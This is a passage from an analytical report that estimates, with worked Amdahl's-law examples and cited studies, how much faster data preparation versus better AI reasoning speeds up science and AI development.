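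Researchers who test their ideas on a computer don't have to wait for laboratory experiments. An economist who has harmonized the tax records of two countries can test a new hypothesis the same afternoon, so faster preparation could shorten the whole study. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery sooner in computational fields for this reason, but notes that they still need computing power and high-quality data. Researchers at Google DeepMind see checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest new problem for science funders, but the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls for new ways to make datasets ready for agents. Data preparation may therefore remain a constraint in computational fields.

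## Does faster data preparation speed research more than better reasoning?

On a project that starts with messy data, faster preparation probably saves more days than faster reasoning. But better reasoning could do more for research as a whole if it helps scientists choose ideas that turn out to be right, because a failed project wastes the laboratory work as well as the data work. Some evidence suggests that AI can choose better ideas, but it comes from only a few cases.

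### A 100-day project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The rest takes as long as before, which limits the total gain. *Amdahl's law* applies to any job whose steps follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the time that an improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

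Suppose a biology study takes 100 days, with 30 for data preparation, 25 for design and analysis, 35 for laboratory work and 10 for writing. (The numbers are invented.) If preparation becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3 days and the whole study takes 73. Better reasoning would mainly shorten the 25 days of design and analysis.

| Change | Length of the study | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation twice as fast | 85 days | 1.18 |
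| Preparation ten times as fast | 73 days | 1.37 |
| Preparation takes no time | 70 days | 1.43 |
| Design and analysis twice as fast | 87.5 days | 1.14 |
| Design and analysis ten times as fast | 77.5 days | 1.29 |
| Design and analysis take no time | 75 days | 1.33 |

Doubling the speed of data preparation speeds up research by a factor of 1.18, hardly more than the 1.14 from doubling the speed of analysis. A tenfold gain in preparation raises its figure to 1.37, but most of the difference between 1.37 and 1.14 comes from the assumption that preparation speeds up more than analysis.

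GPT-5.2 set up data integration projects about ten times as fast as students did, but that doesn't include time for a person to check the result. In the Seoul hospital study, where people did check, the total time fell by a factor of only 2.2. If data preparation in the 100-day study sped up by that factor, the study would take about 84 days, a speed-up of 1.19.

How much faster data preparation speeds up research depends as much on the share of time researchers spend on it as on how much faster it gets. Academics who only do research probably spend 14 to 45 percent of their time preparing data, so removing all of that work would make them between 1.16 and 1.82 times as fast.

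Waiting for access to data reduces these gains. If the team first waits 180 days for permission to use hospital records, the study takes 280 days, and preparing the data ten times as fast cuts that to 253. The study is then 1.11 times as fast, compared with 1.37 times without the wait.

The time saved also depends on whether the steps can overlap. If the team could prepare the data during the 35 days of laboratory work, the study would take only 70 days even without faster preparation. Speeding up preparation would then save labour but would not produce the result sooner.

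### Choosing projects that succeed

The calculations above assume that every study succeeds. Suppose only one in five does. The team then needs five studies, or 500 days, for each success. If better reasoning helps the team choose ideas and raises the success rate to one in three, it needs three studies, or 300 days. Successes then come 1.67 times as fast, even though each study still takes 100 days.

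| | One study in five succeeds | One study in three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100-day studies | 500 days per success | 300 days per success |
| 73-day studies, with faster preparation | 365 days per success | 219 days per success |

Better reasoning would match the benefit of preparing data ten times as fast if it raised the success rate of studies from 20 to 27.4 percent. It would match the benefit of eliminating preparation time if it raised the rate to 28.6 percent. If every study succeeded, the team would make discoveries five times as fast, while eliminating preparation time would make discovery at most 1.43 times as fast.

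Better choices about which studies to run are especially valuable when the laboratory is always busy. If each study occupies it for 35 days, it can handle about ten a year, however quickly the data arrive. Raising the success rate from one in five to one in three would then increase discoveries from two a year to more than three. Faster data preparation would only lengthen the laboratory's queue, which many scientists say is already growing.

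A weakness of this argument is that a team can raise its success rate by choosing easier questions. About half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encourages safer projects. If discoveries made at a success rate of one in three were worth only 60 percent as much as those made at one in five, the team would gain nothing, because 300 days divided by 0.6 is 500 days.

Faster preparation can also help researchers drop bad ideas early. Suppose existing data would expose half of the failures before any laboratory work. In every five studies, the team could stop two after preparation, design and analysis, which together take 55 days per study. It would then need 410 days per success, or 275 if preparation were ten times as fast. That is a speed-up of 1.49 instead of 1.37. The gain is larger because the team prepares data for every idea but takes only some of them to the laboratory.

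Errors in data preparation can lower the success rate. A researcher who relies on mislabelled samples, such as those from healthy volunteers in the COVID-19 studies, may abandon a correct hypothesis. Better data and better reasoning can therefore both improve the choice of projects.

### Can AI choose better ideas?

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system in which many agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. According to the company, Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two drugs based on the literature and his long experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

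Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than people do. If two of the five work, there is a 30 percent chance that both would be among the three Co-Scientist chose, even if it chose no better than people. The tests also used cells, and many drugs that work in cells fail in patients.

In another case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Their result was still unpublished when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later the system returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's. Starting with that idea might have saved the researchers years, though they would still have needed experiments to confirm it. Google DeepMind, which built the system, chose both examples, so they don't show how often its top-ranked idea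 is wrong.

A physicist's experience suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't lead to better questions. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) writes that academic scientists often feel a disconnect between the hard problems models solve and what models do for their own work. Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude and used it to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but of little scientific interest until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

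Most scientists seem to expect AI to help more with speed than with making choices. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would complete research tasks faster.

### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers can't make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one. Economists call such tasks complements. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares them to left and right shoes, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. With substitutes, such as butter and margarine, someone who has plenty of one can do without the other.

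Most research tasks fall between these extremes. Economists describe how easily one task can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for perfect complements and rises as replacement becomes easier. Kwa gives a formula for the overall gain when researchers spend their time where it helps most. With the letters used above, it is:

speed-up = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

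When σ = 0, this formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it would divide by zero, so its limit, s to the power p, replaces it. The table applies the formula to the 100-day study.

| σ | Preparation ten times as fast | Preparation takes no time | Design and analysis twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | No limit | 1.19 |

A large speed-up in one task is therefore much more valuable when that task can easily replace others. For example, a team that can prepare an archived dataset in three days might answer its question by combining ten old experiments instead of running a new one. This is realistic for a question about which genes are active in healthy lung tissue, since the archives contain many such samples, but impossible for a question about a drug that nobody has yet given to a patient.

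Nobody seems to have measured σ for data preparation. Kwa infers a value of at least 0.5 for programming at Anthropic, whose staff produced eight times as much code as before. If programming had taken half of their time and nothing could replace their other work, useful code output could at most have doubled. But Kwa acknowledges that some of the additional code may have been wordy or barely useful, and evidence about programmers at an AI company is a poor guide to biologists' work.

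Most economists who model AI in research assume that progress on one task can't easily make up for slowness in another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several of these models. In one from 2017, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, AI can take over generating ideas, but growth still depends on the parts of the economy that are hard to improve. The slow tasks are known in later models as "weak links". These models imply that researchers gain most by improving whichever task is slowest, and that data preparation stops being that task once it is fast enough.

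*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research tasks into those that only people can do and those that AI can do. In its model, better technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In Amdahl's terms, the first change raises *s* and the second raises *p*.

In the 100-day study, once AI prepares data ten times as fast, doubling that speed saves only another day and a half, while extending the tenfold gain to design and analysis saves 22.5 days. Better reasoning probably helps mainly in the second way, by letting AI take on work it couldn't do before. The model describes AI research, but the same arithmetic applies to other fields.

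*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from AI depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on the share AI can do, partly because handovers take time. Suppose AI completes six preparation steps in three days, and each handover to a person takes half a day. If AI can do all six steps in a row, with one handover at the end, the work takes 3.5 days. If a person has to answer a question after every step, it takes six. A model that could answer more of these questions correctly would shorten the preparation even if it ran no faster.

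### Anthropic's scenarios

The most detailed estimates of what AI could do for research come from Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's November 2026 report on how scientists use Claude. They combined SciNet's data on research tasks with an economic model. One scenario assumes that scientists everywhere use what AI can already do. The other assumes that AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Radar Digital gives these results:

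| Field | Output with current AI | Output with all non-physical steps automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | Up to 15 or 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Up to 15 or 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The first scenario rests on an estimate that AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38 percent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. By Amdahl's law, removing 27 percent of the hours makes research 1.37 times as fast, and removing 52 percent makes it 2.08 times as fast. This is almost the same range of gains as in the first scenario, so that scenario is roughly what one would expect if scientists put every hour they saved back into research.

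The second scenario is harder to reproduce. Laboratory scientists spend 40 percent of their time on physical activities. If that time stayed the same and everything else took no time, output could rise only 2.5 times, less than the scenario's three or four times. The difference may arise because the model allows researchers to substitute some tasks for others, or because physical steps make up a smaller share of costs than of hours.

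In both scenarios, research budgets stay the same and scientists adopt AI widely. The model leaves out part of the cost of equipment and materials, which matters most in laboratory fields. Suppose materials take up 30 percent of a laboratory's budget and each study needs as much of them as before. Even if researchers' time cost nothing, the budget could pay for only 3.3 times as many studies.

The model also largely leaves out the quality of the hypotheses, so the scenarios provide little evidence about whether AI picks better projects, the assumption that reversed the ranking in the earlier example. Useful discoveries could increase faster than in the scenarios if AI raises the success rate, or more slowly if it leads laboratories to test many plausible but wrong ideas.

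These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* points out that a language model judged how well AI could do each task. No one has observed a whole field double its output because of AI. The scenarios also assume that AI speeds up many tasks at once, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from faster data preparation.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

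The best-known example of why prepared data matters is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Scientists deposit their structures in a standard format, and the archive's staff check them. AlphaFold's developers could therefore use decades of work by thousands of laboratories without first finding out what each one meant by its labels.

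But most of the effort behind the archive went into laboratory work. Scientists had to produce each protein, and often had to crystallize it and measure how the crystals scattered X-rays. The archive's managers have put the cost of replacing one structure at roughly $100,000, which comes to about $17 billion for 170,000 structures. Automated curation would have saved some of the staff's time, but it couldn't have produced the structures.

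The data alone didn't solve the problem either. Other teams and the developers of the first version of AlphaFold could use the same public archive. That version won the 2018 round of CASP, a regular competition to predict unpublished protein structures. It scored about 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, and the second version scored 87 in 2020. The system its developers described in 2021 was trained on structures released by April 2018, before the first version competed.

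Most of the improvement therefore came from a better design, although the second version also used a larger collection of protein sequences. The case shows that good data and good ideas can be complements. The second version needed the archive to learn from, but it also needed the new design to get much more out of that data, because older methods had already got most of what they could. People devised the design, so the case doesn't show what better reasoning in language models would do.

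Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, finds that the clearest scientific breakthroughs tend to come in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science. Having the most sophisticated mathematical models seems to matter less.

Developers have trained many AI weather forecasting systems on ERA5, a record that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining decades of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere every hour on a regular grid, so developers don't have to reconcile readings from different instruments themselves. One recent system, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, according to Stanford HAI.

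Well-prepared data can also make up for a smaller model. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, did better than one with 40 billion. GPN-Star uses the genomes of many species, lined up so that matching positions can be compared. Someone has to prepare these alignments, but they give the model evidence about which positions evolution has preserved.

This pattern doesn't prove that data infrastructure caused the breakthroughs. Predictions of protein structures and weather are easy to score because anyone can compare them with later measurements. Easy scoring helps developers improve a model, and it also helps researchers agree on a standard data format. A field such as anthropology might still see few breakthroughs even if all its data were tidy, since researchers would disagree about what counts as a correct prediction.

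### Mathematics without datasets

Mathematics is the strongest case for reasoning over data preparation. During 2026, AI systems solved many long-open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in September. A mathematical problem usually fits in a few sentences, so there are no patient records to merge or units to convert. Von Hippel (2026) writes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that progress in the field comes from new ideas.

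One test came close to isolating reasoning ability. In February 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, so that no model could have learned the answers. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had the best result, solving six within the week allowed. It uses one model to write proofs and another to look for flaws and send the proofs back for correction.

Suppose a mathematical project takes 100 days, with 80 spent finding a proof and 20 spent reading and writing. Finding the proof ten times as fast would cut the project to 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast overall. Faster data preparation would save no time, because the project has no data to prepare.

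Mathematics still depends on some shared curation. Many AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers have spent years building its library of definitions and theorems, and they had to agree on a single definition for each concept, much as hospitals have to agree on codes. But this work is already done when a new problem comes along, so it adds little time to each project.

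Automatic checking also lets researchers reject wrong attempts quickly. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and only one is correct, Lean can find it without a person reading the other 999. A laboratory that had to spend 35 days on each wrong idea could not work this way. The same reasoning would therefore achieve less in biology than its success in mathematics suggests, because the model would need to be right much more often.

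Even in mathematics, later steps can become the new bottleneck. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

Some theoretical work depends on completing a very long calculation, not on new ideas or data. Von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out a particle physics calculation that researchers understood in principle but considered infeasible. Claude completed it within about a month. A comparison of only data preparation and reasoning would leave out this ability.

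### Can we separate data preparation from reasoning?

One objection to the comparison is that models prepare data better because they reason better. Recognizing that a glucose of 0 means "missing" takes some reasoning, and so does noticing that a tumour's size is in the column for its depth. Google DeepMind writes that sharper reasoning helps agents decide which tools to use and catch their own mistakes. If so, a gain in reasoning is also a gain in data preparation, and it makes no sense to ask which matters more.

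Data preparation and reasoning seem even harder to separate in real research tasks. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark based on scientists' working problems, an agent gets the scientific context but no set method. It has to decide how to inspect the data, choose the calculations and check the results as it goes. An agent that finds a strange cluster of values during the analysis may have to go back and clean the data again.

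Experiments can partly separate the effects of faster data preparation and better reasoning by changing only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older one reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

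This is good evidence that a better model can speed up a whole task, but it was a pilot, and the task involved little or no data preparation. A new model may also differ from an old one in its knowledge, speed and training with tools, so the gain may not come only from better reasoning.

Several studies described earlier made similar comparisons on data work. The full version of GPT-3 was good at finding errors in a table, while a small version was almost useless. But Claude Opus 4.7 was not significantly better than the much older GPT-4o at labelling biology experiments. Other studies kept the same model and improved its data or tools. Agents found the right samples far more reliably once experts had labelled the samples, and checks against the contents of the data cut silent errors by more than a quarter.

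The objection is therefore only partly right. A model needs some reasoning ability, but once it has enough, better data and tools can matter more than a newer model. These studies measured accuracy, though, so they don't show how much sooner researchers would have finished their work.

High scores on general tests don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capabilities.

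A better experiment would change both things at once. Researchers would randomly assign scientists to an older or a newer model, and to raw data or data that experts had already prepared. The results might look like these invented ones, which give the average time to reach a correct finding:

| | Raw data | Prepared data |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 days | 12 days |
| Newer model | 10 days | 8 days |

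The newer model saves ten days on raw data but only four on prepared data. About six of the ten days therefore come from handling messy data better, and the other four from the rest of the work. If it saved ten days in both columns, we would conclude that it helped mainly with the analysis.

The same figures would also show how much it is worth paying experts to prepare data. Their work saves each person who uses the data eight days with the older model, but only two with the newer one. A laboratory with a limited budget might leave routine relabelling until better models are available and spend its money on recording details that no model can recover later, such as whether its patients had fasted.

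## Does automated data work speed up the development of AI itself?

Better training data has saved AI developers a great deal of computing power, and language models now do much of the work of improving it. It is unclear how much this automation speeds up AI development, because published figures on its pace don't separate data work from everything else that researchers do.

Unlike most scientists who prepare data, AI developers can test a dataset by training a small model on it and scoring the model, so they don't have to rely on opinions about what good data look like.

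### Preparing the text a model learns from

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it practises predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* lists web pages, code, images, audio and video as the ingredients for one model, and names deduplication and safety filtering among the preparation steps. Companies rarely publish much more than this, so the detailed evidence comes mostly from open projects. Their work usually has four steps:

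1. **Extracting the text.** A program removes menus, advertisements and computer code from each web page.
2. **Filtering.** Rules and small models discard spam, gibberish and pages that would teach a model little.
3. **Deduplicating.** A program compares short runs of words to find pages that are nearly identical, then keeps one copy.
4. **Mixing.** The developers decide how much of the training text should be code, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and so on.

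Language models have become most useful in filtering. In 2024 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from the web. To pick out the educational pages, they had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on those scores, ran it over the whole collection and discarded every page that scored below 3. This removed 92 percent of the text, and the rest became FineWeb-Edu.

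A person who spent a minute on each of the 460,000 pages would need about 7,700 hours, or four years of full-time work. Running Llama 3 on all 15 trillion tokens would have been very expensive, so the small classifier was as important as the large model.

A large language model isn't always the best filter for training data. In DataComp-LM, a contest that Jeffrey Li and colleagues presented in 2024, entrants all use the same training program and change only the data. Among the filters its organizers tested, a simple classifier that favoured pages resembling clear answers to questions did better than asking a language model whether each page was useful.

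Models can also rewrite web pages. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters turn them into encyclopedia-style text or into questions and answers. In 2025 Maini and others at the company DatologyAI described BeyondWeb, which developed the idea further. Rewriting can make a badly written page with useful facts usable, but it can also add mistakes.

Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models in 2025 to find out when training text produced by language models helps. Training on rewritten web pages alone worked no better than training on ordinary ones, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text worked much better than either. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text than models of that size, so a more capable model may add little to this kind of data work.

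### Building practice tasks and tests

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Each task needs an environment, which includes the files and tools the model can use and a way to score the result. A coding environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass only once the model has fixed the bug.

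Building these environments by hand is slow because every project needs its own software and settings. SWE-smith, which John Yang and colleagues presented in 2025, automates much of the work. An agent helps install a public project, then a language model and other tools insert bugs into it. SWE-smith keeps only the bugs that make at least one existing test fail. The researchers used it to make about 50,000 practice tasks from 128 projects.

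Tasks of this kind are easy to make in large numbers because the original program already contains the correct answer. Tasks such as writing a good research proposal are harder to automate because nobody has a test that reliably separates good answers from bad ones.

Evaluations, the tests that developers use to compare models, need the same care. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, and rejected 68 percent of them, often because the description was too vague or the tests would fail a correct solution. GPT-4o solved 33 percent of the 500 tasks in the new version, compared with 16 percent of the original set. Some of the gain may have come from a different mix of tasks, but anyone who relied on the original set would have underestimated the model.

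Errors like these can do more harm in training than in evaluation. If a test rejects correct solutions, reinforcement learning trains the model to avoid them.

### Reading experiment logs

A training run produces a continuous record of the model's errors, the state of the chips and any software failures. Someone has to notice when a run is going wrong and work out whether the cause is a broken chip, a programming mistake or a bad batch of text.

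Ordinary software already does a lot of this work. Meta reported 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Automatic tools dealt with nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. An agent that handled those three cases would have been useful but wouldn't have shortened the run by much.

Agents probably save more time when researchers compare experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a new filter helped may have to look through 200 old runs in which colleagues used different names for the same setting. Reconciling those names is harmonization, much like matching "GLU" to "fasting_glucose". Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many hours AI companies save on this work.

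### Experiments that change only the data

Researchers measure the value of a dataset by training models of the same design on different data and comparing how much training each needs to reach the same result. A simple example is comparing different mixtures of text. In 2023, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues presented DoReMi, a method that uses a small model to choose the proportions of different kinds of text for a larger one.

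| Experiment | Change to the data | Training needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi (2023) | Different proportions of the same sources | 38% |
| Maini and colleagues (2024) | Rewritten pages added to the originals | About 33% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Educational pages only | About 10% |
| BeyondWeb (2025) | Several kinds of rewriting | As little as 13% |
| Kang and colleagues (2025) | One-third rewritten text | 10 to 20% |

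These savings can't be multiplied together, because each experiment started from different data and measured success differently. The FineWeb-Edu figure, for example, applies to one test of school and university subjects and is relative to older collections. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits from a large figure for BeyondWeb.

Comparisons between finished models are less informative. DataComp-LM used its best data to train a model that scored 64 percent on that same test of school and university subjects. Meta's similar-sized Llama 3 model scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. The two models also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in computing power to data.

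In the longest comparison, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. If they were fully independent, the combined reduction would be a factor of about 44.

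Spread evenly over six years, a factor of 12 means that better data alone halved the necessary computing power about every 20 months.

All of these models were tiny. The largest training budget was about a thirty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model can store little, so what it learns from a bad page takes up room it could have used for a better one, while a large model may have room for both.

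Strict filtering also leaves less text. FineWeb-Edu has about 1.3 trillion tokens, so training a model on 15 trillion tokens from it would take more than 11 passes. Repeating text that often works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

The comparison also understates the importance of model design. Many design changes let researchers train much larger models without the training failing, and an experiment on small models can't measure that benefit.

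### Better data and cheaper data work

These experiments measure the value of better data, which is different from the value of preparing data more cheaply. In an invented example, a company plans a $100 million training run, and a new dataset lets it reach the same result for $50 million. Preparing the dataset took five engineers six months and cost $1.5 million. If an agent had produced an identical dataset for free, the company would have saved only another $1.5 million, compared with the $50 million the dataset saves no matter who prepares it.

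The agent might also finish in a week instead of six months, but the company would have its new model sooner only if the dataset, and not a lack of chips, was delaying the training run.

Cheaper data work matters more when it leads to data that nobody would otherwise have made. FineWeb-Edu is a plausible example. Paying people $20 an hour for 7,700 hours of scoring would have cost about $150,000, which an open project would have struggled to afford, though a large AI company could easily have done so.

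Agents could also try many more versions of a dataset. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training text by trial and error. An agent can change a filter, train a small model, check the score and try again. The gains from data since 2019 might therefore have come much faster with today's agents.

There is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection of web pages. Rewriting the pages may extend the supply of text, and the results from Kang and colleagues are encouraging. Patel and Han didn't test rewritten text, and they warn that if it helps only a little, the main source of progress in pretraining could stall.

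### How much of AI researchers' time is data work?

The task descriptions in the US government's O*NET database are too vague to answer this question. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate inventory for AI research, with more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category, on running systems, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

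Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

The inventory doesn't include how long each task takes, so it can't yet show what share of researchers' time is data work. Counting tasks would be a poor substitute, because if 15 of 60 tasks involved data, they could take up 5 percent of the week or half of it.

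Data scientists in companies probably spend 26 to 45 percent of their time preparing data. If AI researchers spend the same share, eliminating that work would make them at most 1.35 to 1.82 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. That range is a guess, because data scientists mostly study a company's existing records, while AI researchers also design models and run large experiments. Many AI companies also buy labels and practice tasks from other firms, and a survey of researchers would not count the hours those firms spend.

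The companies could find this out fairly easily. Epoch AI suggests surveying AI researchers about how much AI helps with each task, and sorting companies' internal usage records by task. If the researchers also reported the hours they spend on each task, the survey would show how much data work there is and how much of it AI has taken over.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research and development as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, adds that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

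*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 75 percent of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes made largely with AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. But around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts can both be true. Suppose a lab's models used to improve by 10 points a year, but the easy gains have run out and people alone would now manage only 7. If AI contributes the other 3, it accounts for 30% of the progress even though progress has not sped up.

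The accounts also cover different periods. The safety report came out with the first Gemini 4 model, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking after Google had released four in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes the four as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that the models' abilities are improving faster.

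It is doubtful whether Kavukcuoglu was crediting data work. Faisal lists generating training data among the things AI now does for researchers, alongside designing models, tuning settings and finding bugs. But the list is the article's own explanation of self-improvement, not a quotation. The News International gives a similar list that leaves out data work.

### OpenAI's faster pretraining

OpenAI has published measurements that don't rely on people's impressions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

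OpenAI released the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from 2 percent to 14 percent.

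The losses alone can't show what caused the change, because better training text, a better design, a larger model and more computing power all lower a model's loss. The test also used code, so a company that put more code in its training text would probably get a lower loss on it, even if its models improved little at anything else.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum page, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 then brought together the research that people had done in the meantime. Once the problems were fixed, the company could also put to use computing power that it had not been able to use well before.

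The loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, and by about 0.04 in the two years before. If the total fall were spread evenly over the whole period, the rate would be 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of seven times. By this rough calculation, delayed research could account for much of the apparent acceleration, but something else, such as more computing power or help from AI, would have to account for the rest.

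The measurement may also be partly at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during this period and may not have adjusted the losses for the change. A model that splits text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token isn't comparable with that of a model that uses shorter ones. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

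Pretraining is also only part of AI development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In that period, people who built practice tasks may have contributed more to progress than people who filtered web pages, although pretraining loss does not measure the task builders' contribution.

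Reinforcement learning may also explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, which many people attribute to coding agents. The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled a year later. If agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, we might expect a company to have sped up twice, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once.

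### Computing power, judgement and checking

Even if agents made all data work instant, AI researchers would still need computing power to test the results. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to develop the FineWeb dataset. Training them would take a single advanced chip about 80,000 hours. With 100 such chips running day and night, it would take about 33 days, however quickly someone wrote the data filters.

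Datasets can wait for computing power just as hypotheses wait for laboratory time. If a team has enough computing power for 100 test runs a month, agents that prepare 1,000 datasets help it no more than agents that prepare 100, unless they also help the team choose which datasets to test.

Tests on small models use less compute but can give misleading results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements to training methods help small models little and large ones much more. Data filtering may instead help small models more, if bad pages harm large models less. In both cases, a company has to confirm the result at a larger scale before relying on it. Davidson nevertheless doubts that this will slow progress much, given how companies probably measure their improvements.

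Computing power may not have been the main limit on AI research so far. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson infers from METR's findings that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. That contradicts economists who expected computing power to hold back progress from the start, but a shortage could still appear later. The estimate covers all of AI's help with research and doesn't separate out the speedup from automated data preparation.

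Human judgement about what to try is harder to measure. FineWeb's developers assumed that removing every duplicate from the whole collection would improve it. The result was disappointing, so they trained one model on the pages they had kept from an old batch and another on the pages they had discarded from it. The second model performed better. An agent could easily have run that comparison, but someone first had to suspect that the standard advice about removing duplicates was wrong.

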